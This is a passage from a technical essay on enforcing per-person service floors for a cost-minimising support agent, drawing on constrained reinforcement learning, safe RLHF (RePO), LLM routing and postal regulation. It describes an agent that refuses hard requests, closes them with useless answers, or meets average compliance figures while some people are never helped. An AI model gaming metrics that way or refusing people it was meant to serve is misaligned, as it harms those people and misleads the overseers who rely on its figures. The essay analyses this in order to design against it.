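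A per-request guarantee requires the agent to serve every request that qualifies, which costs 250 if all of them qualify. Because the guarantee involves no averaging, the agent can save money only by deciding that a request doesn't qualify. That decision needs a written standard and a right of appeal, and an agent rewarded for low cost shouldn't make it alone.

### A minimum probability for each person

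Research on restless bandits has produced a floor that applies to each person and works within a fixed budget. In *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) consider a planner who can call only $k$ of $N$ patients at each step. They first confirmed that an index policy can neglect someone completely. In 515 of 1,000 simulations with two patients and one call a day for a year, one patient's index was higher in every possible situation, so the other could never get a call.

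A natural remedy is to guarantee each patient at least one call in every period of, say, 18 days. Herlihy and colleagues explain why the usual method, an index policy, doesn't work with this guarantee. An index policy is fast because it calculates each patient's index separately, but whether a patient gets a call depends on how their index compares with everyone else's. To meet the guarantee, the policy must be able to move any overdue patient into the top $k$, which it can't do by considering each patient alone. Raising the index of every overdue patient doesn't work either, because many patients may become overdue together and an arbitrary tie-break could leave some of them out. Planning for all the patients jointly would avoid this, but the computation quickly becomes too large.

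Their method, ProbFair, instead guarantees patient $i$ a fixed probability $p_i$ of a call at every step. Each $p_i$ lies between a minimum $\ell$ and a maximum $u$, and the probabilities of all the patients add up to $k$. The minimum must be above zero and can't exceed $k/N$, the equal share.

To choose the probabilities, ProbFair calculates how much time each patient would spend in the good state in the long run. Let $g_i$ be the probability that the patient moves from the bad state to the good one, and $h_i$ the probability that they stay in the good one. Both depend on $p_i$, because a call improves them. The long-run share of time in the good state is

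$$f_i(p_i) = \frac{g_i(p_i)}{1 - h_i(p_i) + g_i(p_i)}$$

For example, suppose a call raises a patient's chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.3 and their chance of staying well from 0.8 to 0.9. The patient is well about 33% of the time without calls, about 39% with a one-in-ten chance of a call at each step, and 75% with a call at every step.

ProbFair maximizes the sum of these shares. For some patients, each increase in $p_i$ adds less than the one before, and for the rest it adds more. The algorithm tries different ways of dividing the calls between these two groups. For the first group, it finds the best probabilities with standard optimization. For the second, Herlihy and colleagues prove that every patient should get the minimum or maximum probability, except at most one who falls in between, much as the desk has at most one marginal type. Some patients therefore get exactly the minimum.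 At each step, a rounding procedure selects exactly $k$ patients while keeping each patient's chance of selection at $p_i$.

The main experiment simulated 100 patients over 180 steps, with 20 calls per step, and averaged the results over 100 runs. In the table below, benefit is scaled so that it is 0% with no calls and 100% under the index policy. Unevenness measures how far the distribution of calls is from an equal division, and is also 100% under the index policy. The "reserved calls" method uses the index policy but sets aside some calls, at random points in each period, for patients who have not yet had their guaranteed call.

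| Method | Minimum calls per patient in 180 steps | Benefit | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index policy | None | 100% | 100% |
| Index policy with a reward that encourages fairness | None | 85.1% | 95.8% |
| ProbFair | 10 expected | 88.7% | 81.8% |
| Reserved calls | 10 guaranteed | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| ProbFair | 18 expected | 80.8% | 60.0% |
| Reserved calls | 18 guaranteed | 81.5% | 52.7% |
| Round-robin | 36 guaranteed | 57.0% | 0% |

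Changing the reward to encourage fairness lost about 15% of the benefit and barely changed the distribution of calls. An explicit minimum changed the distribution much more. ProbFair's loss comes mostly from its minimum. When Herlihy and colleagues removed the minimum, ProbFair still achieved 97.4% of the index policy's benefit, even though it ignores each patient's current state.

They also tested ProbFair on a model of patients who use a breathing machine for sleep apnoea, where the intervention was support such as a phone call. They varied the proportion of patients who were unlikely to keep using the machine. Averaged over the ten groups, ProbFair achieved 79.8% of the index policy's benefit, and its results stayed stable as the proportion changed.

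In these simulations, the reserved-calls method did better than ProbFair on both measures and gave a stronger guarantee. A patient with a 1-in-18 chance of a call at every step has a 36% chance of getting none in a given period of 18 steps, an outcome that reserved calls rule out. ProbFair's advantage over the reserved-calls method is a proof that it comes as close as the user wants to the best result for fixed probabilities. An owner who has to answer to individual patients may reasonably prefer reserved calls.

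### Minimum fractions and merit

A minimum selection fraction requires the planner to select each person in at least a set fraction of all steps. It applies to the selections actually made, so bad luck can't leave anyone below the minimum. But as Herlihy and colleagues note, it doesn't restrict how the selections are spread over time. A patient guaranteed 18 calls in 180 steps could get none in the first 162 steps and then one in each of the last 18.

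The right minimum is also hard to know in advance, as Li and Varakantham (2022) point out in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. They replace the minimum with a rule that the planner may not give one person a higher probability of selection than another whose selection would bring a higher long-term reward. Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024) object in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* that a rule of this kind still lets some people receive hardly anything.

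Sood and colleagues also criticize uniform minimums for ignoring how much people differ, and propose selecting each person in proportion to merit. They base merit on the difference between the share of time a patient would spend in the good state with a call at every step and with no calls. For the patient in the example above, this difference is 3/4 − 1/3, or about 0.42. Merit is low for people who would stay well anyway and for people whom calls can't help, but it is always positive, so everyone has some chance of being selected. When the planner has to learn how patients respond, the average gap between its selection probabilities and the fair ones shrinks toward zero over time.

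At the desk, the result depends on what merit means. If help does everyone the same amount of good, all merits are equal and the rule leads to the even policy. If the owner defines merit as help per unit of cost, a hard request has a tenth of a simple request's chance. Even if the agent serves every simple request, it can serve only a third of the medium ones and a tenth of the hard ones, or 71 in total, so it can't meet the 80% floor. Sood and colleagues identify the same difficulty when the planner selects several people at once, because exact proportions may require a probability above 1 for the person with the highest merit, so they restrict their theory to one selection at a time.

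A uniform minimum seems safer for a desk where everyone needs help. Merit is more useful where help does little for some people, provided the owner measures benefit separately from cost.

### Contracts that neglect the busiest hours

Percentage targets can also lead a provider to neglect the people it has promised to favour. In *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, Milner and Olsen describe a call centre that gave contract customers priority over others only in off-peak hours, when priority mattered least. Using an approximation for very busy centres, they proved that this was rational under the usual contract, which sets a percentile of delay, such as 80% of calls answered within a minute.

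Suppose 80 of every 100 contract calls arrive in quiet hours and 20 at the peak. The centre can answer the 80 at once and meet the target before the peak begins. At the peak, it earns more by answering customers who pay for each call, and the contract has no penalty for making the other 20 wait. In *Some phone agreements have a catch* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2005), Olsen explains that these delays can be extremely long and that contract customers can end up with worse service than if they had never signed.

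Milner and Olsen recommend contract terms that reflect the second moment of delay, the average of the squared waiting times. Squaring makes long waits count heavily. If 80 callers don't wait and 20 wait 30 minutes, the average wait is 6 minutes and the average square is 180. If all 100 callers wait 6 minutes, the average wait is the same, but the average square is 36. A target of 80% within one minute allows the first arrangement and forbids the second, whereas a limit of 100 on the average square does the reverse.

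A squared penalty gives the provider a reason to shorten every caller's wait, including the waits of those beyond the 80%. Because the penalty is still averaged, many short waits can offset a few very long ones, but the long ones use up the allowance quickly.

### A second target for late letters

Britain's postal regulator, Ofcom, has adopted another way to protect people whose mail falls outside a percentage target. Ofcom's *Review of the universal postal service and other postal regulation* (2025) lowered Royal Mail's main targets from 93% to 90% of First Class mail delivered by the next working day, and from 98.5% to 95% of Second Class mail delivered within three working days. In return, Ofcom added targets for the "tail of mail", the letters that miss the main target. Royal Mail must deliver 99% of First Class mail within three working days and 99% of Second Class mail within five.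 According to Royal Mail Wholesale, these targets took effect on 1 April 2026.

Royal Mail's tail targets add a second floor to its main delivery target. Ofcom introduced these enforceable targets because some letters had taken weeks to arrive, according to its *Reforming the postal service so it delivers what people need* (2025). Under the main target alone, Royal Mail had no regulatory incentive to hurry a letter that was already late. It now has to deliver 900 of every 1,000 First Class letters by the next working day and 990 by the third working day, but the remaining 10 have no fixed deadline.

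The size of that remainder was disputed. In its January 2025 proposals, Ofcom rejected Royal Mail's suggestion of 96% within two days, because 4 letters in 100 would have had no delivery deadline. It also rejected 99% within five days, which would have let late First Class mail arrive more slowly than Second Class. It proposed 99.5% within three days but settled on 99% in July. A separate rule requires delivery of 99.5% of items, with no time limit.

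Ofcom also sets a floor by place, similar to a per-type floor. Royal Mail must deliver 87% of First Class mail by the next working day in each postcode area, compared with 90% nationally. The gap allows for chance, which affects a small area more than the whole country. Ofcom estimated from past results that virtually every area would reach 86% if the national figure were 90%, so it chose 87% to make the target demanding. Royal Mail asked to be allowed to miss the target in six areas each year. Ofcom refused because the same six could have failed every year.

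Three remote areas, the Hebrides, Kirkwall and Lerwick, are exempt from the local floor, though Royal Mail must report its results there. Hard-to-reach places are like the desk's hard requests, and the people who live there have the least protection. Ofcom also leaves the Christmas period out of its yearly measure of national performance.

A floor protects people only if the provider meets it. In the spring of 2025, before the tail targets applied, 97% of First Class mail arrived within three days and 98.2% of Second Class mail within five (IPC, 2025). Three First Class letters in 100 therefore took longer than three days, while the new target allows only one. Royal Mail's performance against its main targets remains poor. *Royal Mail set to miss first-class delivery target for fourth year* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the company delivered 82.5% of First Class mail and 87.2% of Second Class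 mail on time in the second quarter of its current year, and doesn't expect to meet its targets until April 2027. It has paid £37 million in fines since 2023.

Ofcom is also investigating whether Royal Mail put parcels ahead of letters. Whistleblowers and unions have alleged this, and the company denies it. If the allegation is true, Royal Mail acted similarly to Milner and Olsen's call centre, which used its busiest hours to serve more profitable customers.

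### When the desk can't serve everyone

The desk can't keep a per-request guarantee without enough capacity. Suppose 100 requests take 250 minutes of staff time on average. The time varies with the mix of requests, and nearly half of all sets of 100 will take longer. The owner needs about 295 minutes to cover 95% of sets, and the rest will take more than that. The owner can still guarantee eventual help by letting the overflow wait, as long as average capacity is comfortably above 250 minutes per 100 requests.

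A queue is the right choice for this kind of temporary shortage. The rule should set the order of service and a maximum wait, and require extra staff before waits reach that maximum. A queue doesn't solve a permanent shortage. With only 200 minutes per 100 requests, the desk falls behind by 50 minutes, or about 20 average requests, for every 100 that arrive. After 1,000 requests, about 200 people are waiting. The queue keeps growing until enough people give up, so help goes to those who are able to wait.

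A lottery suits a lasting shortage among people with similar needs, for the reasons Broome gives. With 200 minutes, the desk can give everyone an 80% chance. The rule should name who takes part, set the odds without regard to cost, and require a record of each draw. A rounding procedure like ProbFair's can fill exactly the places available. The owner can also keep a count for each customer to limit runs of bad luck.

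Where needs differ a lot, the owner should give priority by need, and someone has to assess each person's need before the agent estimates the cost. People with minor problems could then wait forever if serious cases keep arriving. To prevent this, the rule can raise a person's priority the longer they wait, or reserve a small share of capacity for the lowest-priority group.

Under any of these rules, the desk can still guarantee everyone a prompt answer and a reason, so they have time to look for help elsewhere.

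## Training an agent to meet the stronger floor

The linear program requires the cost and frequency of every type of request. A developer who lacks these numbers usually trains the agent by trial and error and adjusts the multiplier during training. This mostly works for an average floor. Separate floors for each type of request need separate multipliers, and a per-request guarantee may be easier to enforce by restricting the agent's actions than by training.

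### The training loop

Lagrangian training, or the primal-dual method, repeats four steps:

1. The agent handles a batch of requests with its current policy.
2. The training program measures the share served.
3. The program raises the multiplier if the share is below the floor and lowers it if the share is above.
4. The agent updates its policy to do better at the new price, where each request it serves earns the multiplier minus the cost.

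If $s_k$ is the share served in round $k$ and $\eta$ is the step size, the third step is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(0.8 - s_k)\}$$

Suppose each round has 100 requests in the usual mix, $\eta$ is 1, the multiplier starts at 0.15, and the agent always finds the best policy for the current multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier | Types the agent serves | Share served | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
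| 1–2 | 0.15, then 0.95 | None | 0% | 0 |
| 3–9 | 1.75, rising to 2.95 | Simple | 60% | 60 |
| 10 | 3.15 | Simple and medium | 90% | 150 |
| 11 | 3.05 | Simple and medium | 90% | 150 |
| 12 | 2.95 | Simple | 60% | 60 |

From round 9 on, the agent repeats a three-round cycle, serving 60% in one round and 90% in the other two. The average share served is 80% and the average cost is 120, the same as in the linear program, but no single policy serves 80%. A developer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a desk that serves either 60% or 90%, depending on the round in which training stopped.

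The multiplier is also a running total of the shortfall. In the first eight rounds, the agent serves 280 fewer requests than the floor requires, and the multiplier rises by 2.8. If the agent trains on live traffic, those are requests from real people. Later rounds never make up the shortfall, so the average since the start is only about 77% after 100 rounds and 79.7% after 1,000.

Changing the policy gradually, as most training methods do, doesn't remove the cycle. When the chance of serving a medium request climbs to 2/3, the multiplier is still above 3, so the chance keeps climbing. The desk then exceeds its floor and the multiplier falls, but the chance starts to fall only once the multiplier drops below 3. By the time the chance is back at 2/3, the multiplier is below 3, so the chance keeps falling and the desk misses its floor. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin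 and colleagues, 2026) shows a standard primal-dual method oscillating this way on a problem with only two actions.

### Shortfalls that cancel out

Most theorems about primal-dual methods concern a mixture in which one policy is drawn, once, from all those produced in training. Lu and colleagues object that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw. At the desk, drawing from the repeating rounds again gives a one-in-three chance of getting the 60% policy.

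The same averaging affects guarantees about the training period itself. There are two ways to add up the shortfalls:

$$\text{signed total} = \sum_k (0.8 - s_k), \qquad \text{positive total} = \sum_k \max\{0,\; 0.8 - s_k\}$$

In the signed total, a round at 60% counts as +0.2 and each round at 90% as −0.1, so every cycle adds up to zero. The positive total leaves out the rounds at 90%. After 300 rounds, the signed total is still zero, while the positive total is 2,000 requests.

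Efroni and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this "cancellation of errors". They proved a bound on the positive total for methods that solve linear programs as they learn, but only on the signed total for Lagrangian methods, and left the stronger result as an open question. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can have a signed total of zero and still break its constraint in every second episode. They think the fault is in the algorithms and not only in the proofs, because the algorithms do oscillate in practice.

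The earlier *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proved that the positive total of one Lagrangian method grows no faster than about the square root of the number of episodes. The 2024 paper calls that method computationally inefficient and gives an efficient primal-dual one with a weaker bound. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) then achieved square-root growth with policy optimization. Under square-root growth, quadrupling the number of episodes only about doubles the total shortfall, so bad rounds must become rarer or milder. At the desk, such a bound rules out endless cycling between 60% and 90%. It still permits an agent that settles on the cheapest policy and never serves a hard request, because $s_k$ is an average over all types.

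### Making the last policy meet the floor

A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy, the one a developer would normally deploy. The usual way to obtain it is to give the agent a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The best policy then changes smoothly with the price. With an entropy weight of $\tau$, the agent serves a type that costs $c$ with probability

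$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda - c)/\tau}}$$

For $\tau = 0.5$, a multiplier of about 3.385 produces a share of exactly 80%. The agent serves 99.2% of simple requests, 68.4% of medium ones and about two in a million hard ones, at a total cost of 121. This single policy meets the floor, and training does not push the agent away from it.

Müller and colleagues also pull the multiplier slightly toward zero at each step, which helps the method converge but leaves the final policy below the floor. The multiplier stops moving when the shortfall equals $\tau\lambda$, so with $\tau = 0.01$ and a multiplier of about 3, the policy serves 77% instead of 80%. The developer can shrink this gap by reducing $\tau$ or setting the training target a little above the floor.

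These guarantees can require a great deal of training. Lu and colleagues compare upper bounds on the number of policy updates needed to bring the error below $\epsilon$. The bound is on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ for their slower-moving method, which nearly solves the agent's problem before each change of the multiplier. It is on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ for a simpler version with one policy update per change, and they list $1/\epsilon^{10}$ for the 2024 method of Müller and colleagues. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the three bounds by 4, about 11 and about 1,000. These are worst cases, so actual training may be much faster.

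Other researchers want the constraint to hold in every episode, including the first. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse methods that start from a baseline policy known to satisfy the limit with room to spare. Before each episode, the method estimates pessimistically how far a new policy might exceed the limit. It then draws either the baseline or the new policy and follows it for the whole episode. If the limit is $\alpha$, the baseline's expected total is at most $\beta$, and the new policy's may be as high as $w$, the probability of using the baseline is

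$$\frac{w - \alpha}{w - \beta}$$

Suppose an episode at the desk has 100 requests and a limit of 20 refusals. The baseline serves everyone, and the new policy serves only simple requests, so it refuses 40. The method uses the baseline with probability (40 − 20)/(40 − 0) = 1/2. If the baseline refused 10 requests, the method would have to use it two thirds of the time, which is why Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm first looks for a baseline that is further below the limit.

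They call these limits "hard constraints", but the limits apply to the expected total. At the desk, the agent serves only 60% of requests in half of the episodes, and the constraint still holds in every one of them because the expected total averages over the random draw.

### A multiplier for each type

A single multiplier large enough to get hard requests served also gets every simple and medium request served. To get half of the hard requests served, an owner would therefore have to raise the average floor to 95%, at a cost of 200. A floor that requires serving half of each type and 80% of requests on average would cost 155.

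With a floor of 80% for each type, the training program keeps a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each type and updates it from that type's own share:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(0.8 - s_i)\}$$

The agent compares the cost of each request with the multiplier for its type. The three multipliers settle near 1, 3 and 10, and good service on simple requests no longer lowers the multiplier for hard ones. An 80% average floor with a small added minimum for hard requests gives a multiplier of 3 for every request and an additional 7 for hard ones, so the total for hard requests is again 10. Each multiplier can oscillate as the single one did, so the developer still needs a method with a last-iterate guarantee. Müller and colleagues were the first to prove such a guarantee for primal-dual methods with any number of constraints.

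The hard type's multiplier has to move the furthest. If it starts at zero and moves as in the first example, it rises by 0.8 per round and takes 13 rounds to pass 10. The agent refuses all 130 hard requests that arrive during those rounds. If the multiplier starts at 15, it falls by 0.2 per round for 25 rounds while the agent serves every hard request. The higher start costs an extra 20 per round but turns nobody away, so it is the better choice for training on live traffic.

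Two common features of training software can keep an agent from meeting the floor for hard requests. Many programs cap the multiplier, partly to keep training stable. A cap of 5 does no harm under an average floor of 80%, but it keeps the hard type's multiplier from reaching 10. The other feature is a pull on the multipliers toward zero. If the update above includes this pull with $\tau = 0.01$, simple requests end up one percentage point below their floor, medium ones three points below and hard ones ten points below.

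### Types with few requests

A batch of 100 requests contains about 10 hard ones. If the agent serves each request with probability 0.8, the measured share of hard requests served has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, compared with 4 for the whole batch. The hard type's multiplier therefore fluctuates widely even when the policy is correct.

Some batches contain no requests of a rarer type. If a type makes up 1% of traffic, it is missing from 37% of batches, and the program then has no share to measure. It should leave the multiplier unchanged in those rounds. If it recorded the type as fully served, it would lower the multiplier and give less weight to helping people only because none of them had written in yet.

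The developer can wait until, say, 50 requests of a type have arrived before changing that type's multiplier. A type at 1% of traffic then gets one update per 5,000 requests, which makes a high starting value even more important. If the agent trains on stored or simulated requests, the developer can add more of the rare ones. Per-type shares remain valid, but the program must still weight costs by the real mix of requests.

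Merging several rare types would also give steadier measurements, but the agent could then meet the merged floor by serving the cheapest of them.

### Rectified penalties

Some researchers have tried to stop a language model's good results on one request from offsetting bad results on another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies models that should be helpful without giving harmful answers. One scoring model rates each answer's helpfulness and another rates its harm, with a harm score of zero or less counting as safe. Earlier methods keep the average harm score at or below zero.

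Peng and colleagues call the weakness of this approach "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts, and the answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint, but the second answer is unsafe. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost $C$ with its positive part, $\{C\}^+ = \max\{C, 0\}$. The two costs become 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 shows a violation. The model then maximizes

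$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda\,\{C\}^+\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $R$ is helpfulness and the last term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. After each batch, $\lambda$ increases by an amount proportional to the average of $\{C\}^+$. It never decreases, because no answer can contribute a negative amount. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap it.

The training program splits each batch into safe and unsafe answers. For safe answers, it rewards only helpfulness. For unsafe answers, it combines helpfulness and cost, with more weight on cost as $\lambda$ grows.

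Peng and colleagues trained two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and compared RePO with two methods that constrain the average cost, Safe RLHF and SACPO. Safe RLHF uses Lagrangian training. Late in the training of Alpaca-7B, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. The results on test prompts were as follows:

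| Model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
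| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama3.2-3B's average cost well below the limit of zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. This is good evidence that compensation happens in practice. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the positive part. For the test of Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used a published Safe RLHF model instead of training their own, so other differences in training may have contributed. The cost model used to judge the answers had also guided the training. GPT-4o, which mostly judged answers to a different set of prompts, still rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

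The experiment concerns harmful answers, which a model can avoid by refusing, so a support desk needs a penalty for missed help. Let the violation be 1 if the agent refuses someone who needs help and 0 if it serves them. This number is never negative, so taking its positive part changes nothing. The agent learns to serve everyone because of RePO's other feature, a penalty that rises as long as any violation remains. Once the penalty is above 3, the agent refuses only the 10 hard requests, and the penalty rises by 0.1 per round with the step size used above. It takes about 70 more rounds to reach 10, after which the agent serves everyone at a cost of 250. Rare types of request again wait the longest, and capping the penalty below 10 would leave hard requests unserved permanently.

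For an owner who wants 80% of each type, the positive part applies to each type's shortfall. If $n_i$ is the number of requests of type $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability of serving one, the penalty is

$$\kappa \sum_i n_i \max\{0,\; 0.8 - p_i\}$$

The lowest-cost policy for the average floor leaves medium requests 4 short of their floor and hard ones 8 short. Simple requests are 12 above theirs, which brings the desk's total to 80, but under the stronger floor this surplus can't offset the shortfalls. With any fixed $\kappa$ above 10, the agent's only best choice is to help 80% of each type. Helping one more person costs less than the penalty until a type reaches 80%, when there is no penalty left to avoid.

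### Constraints that still apply to an average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a positive part with a fixed penalty, but they take the average first, so the penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the violation below any chosen $\epsilon$. In practice, they use a moderate penalty without checking that it is as large as the theorem requires.

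At the desk, this becomes a penalty on $\max\{0,\, 80 - \text{served}\}$. Any penalty above 3 per missing request leads to the policy (1, 2/3, 0). Such a penalty usefully removes the tie that caused the oscillation, but even a penalty of 1,000 would lead to the same policy, and hard requests would still go unserved.

Pandit and colleagues chose the average because, they argue, a constraint on every individual answer would have to cover the worst possible answer, "leading to brittle max-violation optimization". Scoring errors make this a real concern, since a single error can make a constraint with no tolerance impossible to satisfy. Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF cost model rated a harmless answer to a novelist's question about picking locks as clearly unsafe, with a score of 0.80, while their own model gave it 0.05.

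The objection is weaker against RePO as Peng and colleagues run it, because they average the positive parts over a batch, so a single error has little effect. Repeated errors matter more, since the penalty can only rise. At the desk, a faulty log that keeps marking a few solved problems as refusals would push the penalty up indefinitely. An owner can guard against this by capping the penalty well above the highest cost of service and checking the log regularly. Per-type floors also avoid most of the brittleness, because they leave some room for error within each type.

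High-confidence methods address a different risk, that a model appears to meet the limit only because the developer's sample was lucky. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) set aside part of the data for a safety test. They train a model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, then use the set-aside data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

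The bound still applies to the expected cost over all prompts. Suppose an agent serves all simple requests, 80% of medium ones and no hard ones, and in a test of 500 requests it serves 84%, as expected. The lower 95% confidence bound on that share is about 81%, so the agent passes.

A separate test for each type would catch this, but it needs enough requests of each type. If the agent serves 18 of 20 hard requests, its measured share is 90%, but the lower bound from the $t$-test that Chittepu and colleagues use is only 78%. That test assumes the sample average is roughly normal, which is doubtful for so few yes-or-no results. They also offer Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this assumption, but confirming a floor of 80% from a measured share of 90% would then take about 150 hard requests, or 1,500 requests in total.

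Chittepu and colleagues treat "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome because the developer can keep the old model. With that outcome, a desk that has no existing agent or staff can't help anyone, so its owner needs a fallback service before running the test.

### A router with a queue of unmet satisfaction

Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, train a router, a program that sends each prompt to one of several language models with different prices. The router learns from feedback which models satisfy a user. It must also meet a chance constraint, which requires a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that, over $T$ prompts, at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the responses satisfy the user.

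For each prompt, the router estimates the probability that each model will satisfy the user and adds a margin for uncertainty, so that it tries models it knows little about. It then picks the model with the lowest value of cost minus $\lambda$ times this estimate. If $Y_t$ is 1 when the user is satisfied and 0 otherwise, the update is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(1 - \epsilon + \rho - Y_t)\}$$

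Anjarlekar and colleagues call $\lambda$ a queue because it stores the deficit in satisfaction. It works like the desk's multiplier, except that it changes after every response and is measured against a target slightly above the floor, by a safety buffer $\rho$. The buffer makes up the kind of shortfall that the desk never recovered in its first example. After $T$ prompts, the total shortfall against the higher target is at most the final value of $\lambda/\eta$. So if the queue stays bounded and the buffer adds up to more than that over the $T$ prompts, the router meets the original floor.

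To keep the queue bounded, Anjarlekar and colleagues assume that the router can always use a fallback model with a known satisfaction rate above the floor. The rate must be the same for every prompt, so a fallback that satisfies 95% of people with simple or medium requests and 40% of those with hard ones breaks the assumption, even though it averages 89.5%. They leave fallbacks whose rate varies with the prompt to future work.

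In simulations with 1,000 prompts, a floor of 80% and a required probability of 95%, the router met the floor in almost all trials. Without the queue or without the buffer, it almost never did. A comparison router that constrained only expected satisfaction also failed the chance constraint. Another experiment used 100 real queries and five real language models, but no actual users. A separate model scored the responses, and a fixed formula turned the scores into simulated satisfaction.

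These simulations use much looser settings than the proof. For $\delta = 0.05$, the theoretical buffer is about $14.8/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.47 for 1,000 prompts. That would raise the router's satisfaction target to 127%, so the theorem can apply only to much longer runs. In the simulations, the buffer was about 0.05, and Anjarlekar and colleagues multiplied the margin for uncertainty by 0.005. The good results are therefore evidence that the method can work with tuning, but the proof doesn't cover them.

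Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the total. Over 1,000 requests, a floor of 80% allows 200 failures, and only about 100 requests are hard, so a desk could fail every hard request and still meet the floor. A desk that used this queue would serve all simple and medium requests whenever $\lambda$ was above 3. Those requests make up 90% of traffic, more than the target of about 85%, so the queue would shrink long before it reached 10.

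Separate queues would give more protection. Anjarlekar and colleagues tested a separate queue for each of three users, and all three received the required satisfaction at a lower cost than with a shared estimate. The desk's owner could keep a queue for each type of request, provided the fallback works for that type. Types with fewer requests need larger buffers. The experiments used a buffer of 0.15 for 100 prompts, so with 100 hard requests the agent would have to aim for 95% to be confident of 80%.

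### Removing the option to refuse

The most direct way to guarantee help is to remove refusal from the agent's permitted actions whenever a person needs help. A separate program checks whether they do, and if so, the agent must either serve the request or hand it to a member of staff. The rule works from the first day, needs no multiplier and treats a rare type like any other. Like any per-request guarantee at the desk, it costs at least 250.

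The owner has to define "serve" carefully, because an agent rewarded for low cost could otherwise send a useless answer and close the request. If the agent passes all the hard requests to staff, they must have time to handle the ten hard requests in every 100, and each one should be logged as unserved until somebody solves the problem.

The guarantee is only as good as the check for need. Let $d$ be the probability that the program detects a person's need, and let $q$ be their chance of help if it doesn't. Their overall chance of help is

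$$d + (1 - d)\,q$$

For hard requests, $q$ is zero under the cheapest policy, so the chance of help equals $d$. Suppose the program detects need in 98% of simple requests, 95% of medium ones and 70% of hard ones. It then detects 94.3% of all need, but three in ten people with hard requests get no help. An average floor of 80% doesn't protect them, because the desk already exceeds it. The owner therefore has to set a minimum detection rate for each type of request.

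As with the agent's random draws, asking again helps only if the result can change between attempts. If the program misses people because they write in a second language or describe the problem in an unusual way, it may miss them every time.

The owner can lower the threshold at which the program reports a need, so that doubtful cases get help. This costs money when people who need nothing use the desk. Suppose the change raises detection of hard requests from 70% to 90% and, for every 100 requests from people in need, makes the agent handle ten needless contacts at a cost of 1 each. Among those 100 requests, two more people with hard problems get help, which costs 20, and the needless contacts cost another 10.

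Another option is to let the agent approve requests on its own but send every proposed refusal to a member of staff, much as Medicare Advantage plans must have denials reviewed by a professional. If reviewers correct 90% of wrongful refusals, the chance of help with a hard request rises from 70% to 97%. This figure assumes reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the agent. They should read the original request, because the agent's summary may leave out the details the agent missed.

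## Testing an agent for people it never helps

An agent can pass every test of its average service while some people who write in never get help. To find them, a tester has to submit each request several times and look for those that fail every time.

### What a compliance figure counts

PROTEUS is a language-model router whose operator can set a minimum accuracy while it is running. Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru (2026), in *PROTEUS*, train it to minimize the expected cost of the models it chooses, subject to

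$$\mathbb{E}_{x,m}\big[p_m(x)\big] \ge \tau$$

where $p_m(x)$ is the probability that model $m$ answers query $x$ correctly and $\tau$ is the operator's target. This is an average floor on accuracy.

The tests of PROTEUS used two benchmarks of stored model answers. RouterBench has 405,000 results from 11 models, and SPROUT has 45,000 queries and 14 models. On both, PROTEUS achieved 100% "floor compliance", the percentage of target levels at which average accuracy reached the target. The same set of results includes rates of 11%, 44% and 67%, all multiples of one ninth, so there were probably nine target levels. If so, 100% means that all nine averages reached their targets. PROTEUS still got about one answer in ten wrong on RouterBench, where its accuracy was 90.1%.

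The desk's agent could get the same score. Suppose the owner sets floors of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% in turn, and the agent follows the cheapest policy for each. It meets all six floors, so its compliance is 100%, but at four of them it serves no hard requests.

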